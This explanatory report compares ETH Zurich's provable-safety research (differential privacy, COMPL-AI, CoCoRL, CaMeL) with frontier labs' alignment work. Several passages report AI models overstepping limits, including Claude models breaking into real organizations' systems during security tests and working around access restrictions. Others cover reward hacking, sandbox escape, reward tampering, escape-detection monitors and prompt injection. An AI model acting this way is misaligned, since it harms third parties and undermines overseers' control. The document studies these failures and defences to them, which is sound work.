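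Ruoss and colleagues concede that even a diligent regulator may build bias into the rule without noticing. They also point out that treating everyone equally badly satisfies individual fairness, and that the method fails if the data producer is dishonest. Still, the mathematics makes the choice of rule explicit. A critic can read the rule, object to its treatment of postcodes and ask for a new proof, which is much harder to do with a lender's general promise not to discriminate.

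### What differential privacy protects

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. A randomised algorithm *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on any individual's data, so it is useless for learning about the population.

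A survey technique shows how the definition works. A clinic asks 1,000 patients whether they have taken an illegal drug. Each patient secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the patient flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. Patients who have taken the drug say yes with 75% probability, and the others say yes with 25% probability. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

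If 300 patients say yes, the clinic can estimate that about 10% have taken the drug, because random answers alone would produce 250 yeses and each percentage point of users adds five. It learns much less about any one patient. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular patient had taken the drug should raise that estimate to 25% after hearing a yes. To train a neural network with the same kind of guarantee, developers limit how far each person's data can move the weights and add random noise to every update.

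The protection depends heavily on ε, which the developer chooses, whereas the norm bound in SafeOpt is a guess about a fact of the world. A large ε gives little protection. With ε = 8, the permitted ratio is almost 3,000, so the theorem would allow an output that was very likely with a person's data and very unlikely without it. The guarantee also weakens for information that several people share. If five relatives each supply data containing the same family secret, the ratio for all five together can reach e^(5ε), which in the survey would be 3⁵, or 243.

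A language model can threaten privacy without revealing anything from its training data. In the 2023 paper *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab, Mark Vero, Mislav Balunović and Vechev tested whether models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from what people had written on Reddit. The best model, GPT-4, got up to 85% of these attributes right with its first guess. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this figure is not an estimate of what current models can do.

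Differential privacy in training would not have prevented this kind of inference. Suppose a user complains to a chatbot about missing the Sechseläuten parade because of a night shift on the ward. Sechseläuten is a spring festival in Zurich, so the user probably lives there and works in a hospital. The model learned about the festival from thousands of public texts, and differential privacy is designed to allow it to learn such widely shared facts. If the user's data was never in the training set, removing it changes nothing and the inequality holds even with ε = 0, but the model can still infer where the user lives.

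Deleting names and addresses from the message would not help either, because the revealing detail is an ordinary remark. Protection would have to apply when people use the model, for instance by limiting what it may infer or who sees the conversation. There is no agreed specification for such protection. A doctor may want the model to infer a patient's likely age from a description of symptoms, but the same inference could harm someone who posts anonymously.

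### From the EU AI Act to a benchmark score

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on developers without defining them in technical terms. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates those duties into tests for language models. The work came from ETH, the Sofia research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that assesses AI models and whose co-founders include Vechev and Krause. The company has a commercial interest in such tests, but the code is open and others can rerun them. One co-author, Nikola Konstantinov, was previously a postdoctoral researcher at the ETH AI Center under Vechev and Fanny Yang (INSAIT, *Dr. Nikola Konstantinov*).

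Guldimann and colleagues started from six principles in the Act, including technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency and fairness. They collected the legal requirements under each principle, restated them as technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks to measure those. Some legal requirements were hard to restate in technical terms. For example, the Act calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", but researchers have no accepted tool for measuring explainability, and the Act does not state how much is appropriate.

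The current version of *COMPL-AI*, a suite from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, lists two calibration benchmarks under interpretability. They measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. That is useful to know, but a perfectly calibrated model could pass both and still give no reason for its answers, so it would not meet Krause's request that an algorithm be able to explain a decision as a person would.

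Guldimann and colleagues ran the first version on 12 prominent models and found none fully compliant. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models struggled with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Guldimann and colleagues suggested that developers had concentrated on capabilities and neglected everything else. They saw a similar imbalance in the benchmarks, as those for capabilities were comprehensive but many others, including those for privacy, were simplistic and gave inconclusive results. In a later run, INSAIT found that DeepSeek's models produced less toxic content than the Llama and Qwen models they were built from.

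The developers have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and are still updating it. They warn that scores from the two versions cannot be compared, even on the same benchmark, because the new version often scores full written answers where the old one used the probabilities a model assigned to each option. Of the 27 current benchmarks, nine measure capabilities and none measures privacy, although privacy remains one of the six principles. The developers also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

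The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. A COMPL-AI score has no legal force under the Code or the rules. Guldimann and colleagues state that the suite is "not an official auditing software", and *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* notes that they propose no threshold for compliance. A score of 0.8 can show that one model did better than another on the same test, but not that it complies with the rules.

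Even a perfect score would not be a guarantee like DeepPoly's. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of prompts of that kind. A service that handles a million such prompts a day could still fail on almost 3,000 of them. The bound also holds only if real prompts resemble the test prompts, and an attacker will look for prompts that do not.

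## How this work compares with alignment research at frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. These labs judge their models' safety mostly from test results, because nobody can write a complete specification for a system that drafts contracts for one user and administers servers for another. *Alignment research* is work on making such systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not.

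### What the labs do

OpenAI starts from the Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Spec's central mechanism, a chain of command that gives every rule and instruction an authority level. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. For example, no user can override the hard rule against helping with a bomb, but a user can get a mocking speech about themselves because the rule against abuse is only a default.

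OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI wants models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address. It concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

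The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old overall, but picked out two changes that concern side effects. Users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. A new top-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

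Anthropic's models had recently failed in just this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

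Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal.

Anthropic also tries to find out why a model misbehaved. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers a preliminary diagnosis of the security incidents, which is that the models may have explained away evidence that the targets were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. To tell these causes apart, researchers edit the record of a run and let the model continue from there. They also use interpretability methods to inspect its internal state. Anthropic found that when edits made it clearer that one exercise was not a simulation, Mythos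 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The false briefing therefore cannot fully explain the behavior.

Monitoring and containment are meant to limit the damage when training fails. During high-risk tests, a classifier now detects attempts to escape the test environment. It blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar sequence, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protections for public use.

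### Systems, harms and evidence

Krause's group tested SOOPER on a race car with one task in one arena, so the researchers could write a formula for unsafe behavior. Frontier labs can only describe most harms in words, because a general-purpose model with internet access can act on any system it reaches, including ones its developers have never heard of.

The difference also affects where learning takes place. SOOPER learns on the real car, so its guarantee has to cover the first attempt. Labs do most of their reinforcement learning in artificial environments, where a mistake should hurt nobody as long as the environment stays isolated. Before the incidents, Anthropic had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. This also rested on an assumption, that the configuration would contain the models, and when that turned out to be false, no other safeguard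 stopped them.

In ETH's work, the definition of harm comes from outside the algorithm. An engineer sets the cost budget, and a regulator writes the similarity rule for a fairness certificate. At a lab, the company that builds the model also writes the rules. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have contributed text. The company also collects public feedback, but internal stakeholders approve the final version. OpenAI argues that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", which is close to Krause's view of fairness. But a hospital can ask an engineer to change a cost budget it dislikes, while a user who dislikes a hard rule in the Model Spec can only complain or change provider.

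A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untried ones, while the labs' evidence comes from cases that have occurred. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in those records, but nobody knows how many the search missed. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set with internet access that contained the fourth incident.

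Test results are also hard to generalise to other settings. Nine failures in 43 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 11% to 35%, and that range applies only to a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. That may well be right, since ordinary users do not ask for a cyberattack, but the 43 runs did not test ordinary use.

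These limits do not make the ETH evidence stronger for the systems that matter most to the labs. SafeOpt's guarantee depends on its norm bound being correct, and DeepPoly cannot certify a large language model. Someone who must decide this month whether to release a model can use a test that found nine failures in 43 runs, but not a proof about a race car.

The two groups also differ in their access to the strongest models. Anthropic could trace incidents through its own logs, rerun them on the same model and train a comparison model on its own training environments. A university can study open models, and ETH has a share of a large supercomputer, but computing time does not give it access to another organization's weights or records. Outsiders depend on what the labs choose to provide. OpenAI has published a suite of tests for compliance with the Model Spec, Anthropic has released one of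 the incident transcripts, and the UK institute received Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. University research has the advantage that other groups can usually repeat it.

### Reward hacking and the missing cost

Both kinds of research draw on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described five ways a machine learning system can cause accidents. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, later co-founded Anthropic. Wendl and colleagues cite the paper for the need to explore safely and for the term *reward hacking*.

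The running example is an office cleaning robot:

- It may break a vase because that is faster than going around it (negative side effects).
- It may switch off its camera because it earns reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It may throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every decision (scalable oversight).
- It may put a wet mop into a socket to see what happens (safe exploration).
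- It may use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Krause's group has worked mainly on safe exploration. The frontier labs have had to deal with all five problems, and reward hacking has become one of their main practical problems. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer and earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. In April, the company froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including hackable rewards and broken tasks.

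Anthropic then tested the effects of such faults by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training misbehaved less severely, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because only the extra training differed. It shows that training on hackable environments can cause severe misbehaviour, but not how much such environments contributed to the real incidents.

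Wendl and colleagues present SOOPER's separate cost budget as a remedy for reward hacking. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 10 points for moving a box, loses 3 for breaking a vase and loses 4 for the time it takes to go around. With a single score, the robot breaks the vase, because that earns it 7 points and the detour earns it 6. If breakages have a separate budget of zero, the robot takes the detour, however many points the box is worth.

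This works only for harms that the cost function includes. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a designer who penalizes broken vases may still forget short circuits and damaged walls. They added that it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. The cost for SOOPER's race car did not include wear, so ruining the motor would not have counted toward the budget.

A separate cost does not help with the robot that switches off its camera, because the fault lies in the reward. The robot breaks nothing, so its cost is zero, and it still collects the full reward for an office without visible mess. If it counts broken vases with the same camera, switching the camera off also hides the cost. Wendl and colleagues have a remedy for what the 2016 paper calls side effects, as long as someone has listed them, but their claim about reward hacking is too broad.

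### Learning the limits from demonstrations

If engineers cannot write down every limit, an algorithm might infer the limits from people who already respect them. Lindner, Chen, Krause and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this, called CoCoRL, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. In their traffic example, drivers have different destinations and tastes, but they all keep their distance and avoid crashes.

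The obvious alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can be unsafe. Suppose a driver is allowed to take a shortcut through a residential street on at most half of all days, and does so on exactly half. A reward function that makes this habit optimal must give the shortcut and the longer route the same reward. But then it is also optimal to break the limit by taking the shortcut every day.

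CoCoRL infers constraints instead of rewards. It describes each demonstrated policy by a few averages, called features, and assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of them. Any mixture of safe policies is then also safe. Take three safe drivers, with the average number of seconds per trip that each spends above a certain speed and close to the car ahead:

| Policy | Seconds at high speed | Seconds close to the car ahead | CoCoRL's verdict |
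|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 2 | Safe (demonstrated) |
| Driver B | 6 | 2 | Safe (demonstrated) |
| Driver C | 2 | 6 | Safe (demonstrated) |
| New policy 1 | 3 | 3 | Safe |
| New policy 2 | 5 | 5 | Not certified |
| New policy 3 | 1 | 1 | Not certified |

The first new policy lies inside the triangle that the three drivers form, so it cannot break any limit that all three respect. CoCoRL excludes the second, which lies outside the triangle and may be dangerous. It also excludes the third, which looks more careful than any of the drivers, because the method does not assume that slower is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. When the averages come from a limited number of recorded trips, the guarantee weakens to a high probability that the policy exceeds the limits by at most a small tolerance.

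The CoCoRL experiments used synthetic demonstrations in a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. In one test, CoCoRL learned only from left and right turns and then had to drive straight ahead. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. Its policies were safe in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned a high reward. When the optimizer found no policy in the set certified as safe, the car stopped before the intersection, which is safe but useless. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward.

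CoCoRL partly solves the problem of the missing cost function, since no one has to write the limits by hand, though someone still has to choose the features. If these include speed and distance but not noise, CoCoRL cannot learn that drivers avoid using the horn at night. Lindner and colleagues name the need to choose features and the need for all demonstrations to be safe as their main limitations. For a general-purpose model, choosing the features is the larger obstacle, because listing everything that might matter on the internet is hardly easier than listing everything forbidden.

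The project had a direct link to alignment research through its funding, which included an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship and a Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship. David Lindner later joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety.

### Could guarantees cover advanced AI?

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for far more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. Such proofs are appealing because tests can miss rare failures, and a capable system might behave differently when it recognizes a test. SOOPER's learned model of the car, cost budget and safety theorem are small versions of these components. Wendl and colleagues cite the proposal in their opening paragraph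 to support the point that agents in the physical world cannot risk catastrophic actions.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. For the threats that matter most, such as an engineered disease, nobody has a model of human biology detailed enough to prove anything useful. The evidence from ETH supports this objection, since engineers cannot reliably bound the norm of a single unknown function, and a model of society would contain far more unknowns.

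Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be imperfect. It may be probabilistic and deliberately cautious, and a guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm. A cautious model can still leave out a crucial fact, as happened in the supposedly offline security tests. Another reply is to choose problems where the model can be nearly exact. Software is the best candidate because programmers define its rules.

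CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti, the ETH professor Florian Tramèr and colleagues at Google, takes this approach. It protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model processes the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a security policy.

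Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has changed that address. The second model will extract the wrong address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted file, so a policy can stop the email or require the user's approval even if neither model detects the attack.

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone still has to write the policies, and users who must approve too many actions may stop reading the requests. An attacker can also falsify a summary, since that requires no forbidden action. CaMeL also doesn't address an agent that causes harm while pursuing the user's own task, as Claude did in the security tests.

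Frontier labs have also influenced work at ETH. ETH, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. To decide how it should answer contested questions, they wrote a charter that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Another language model graded candidate answers to controversial questions against the charter, and training moved Apertus towards answers with higher grades. This method resembles the labs' use of written principles and has no formal guarantee. Academic developers of a general-purpose model, like companies, have no complete specification of how it should behave, although outsiders can examine more of how the academic developers handled the problem.

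### Krause on the risks

In the 2023 interview about a pause in AI development, Krause was more worried about the blind use and abuse of current technology than about AI that escapes human control. The 2026 incidents partly fit the first concern, because people ran powerful models in badly configured tests and trusted a statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic also reports that the models in its four cases stuck to their exercises, never tried to hide their actions and sometimes tried to stop.

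Yet Mythos 5 continued its attack after acknowledging that the harm might be real, and no user had asked it to attack a real organization. Better use of the technology would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed how the model acts when the harm might be real. Krause's two categories are harder to separate for agents like these than for the chatbots of 2023.
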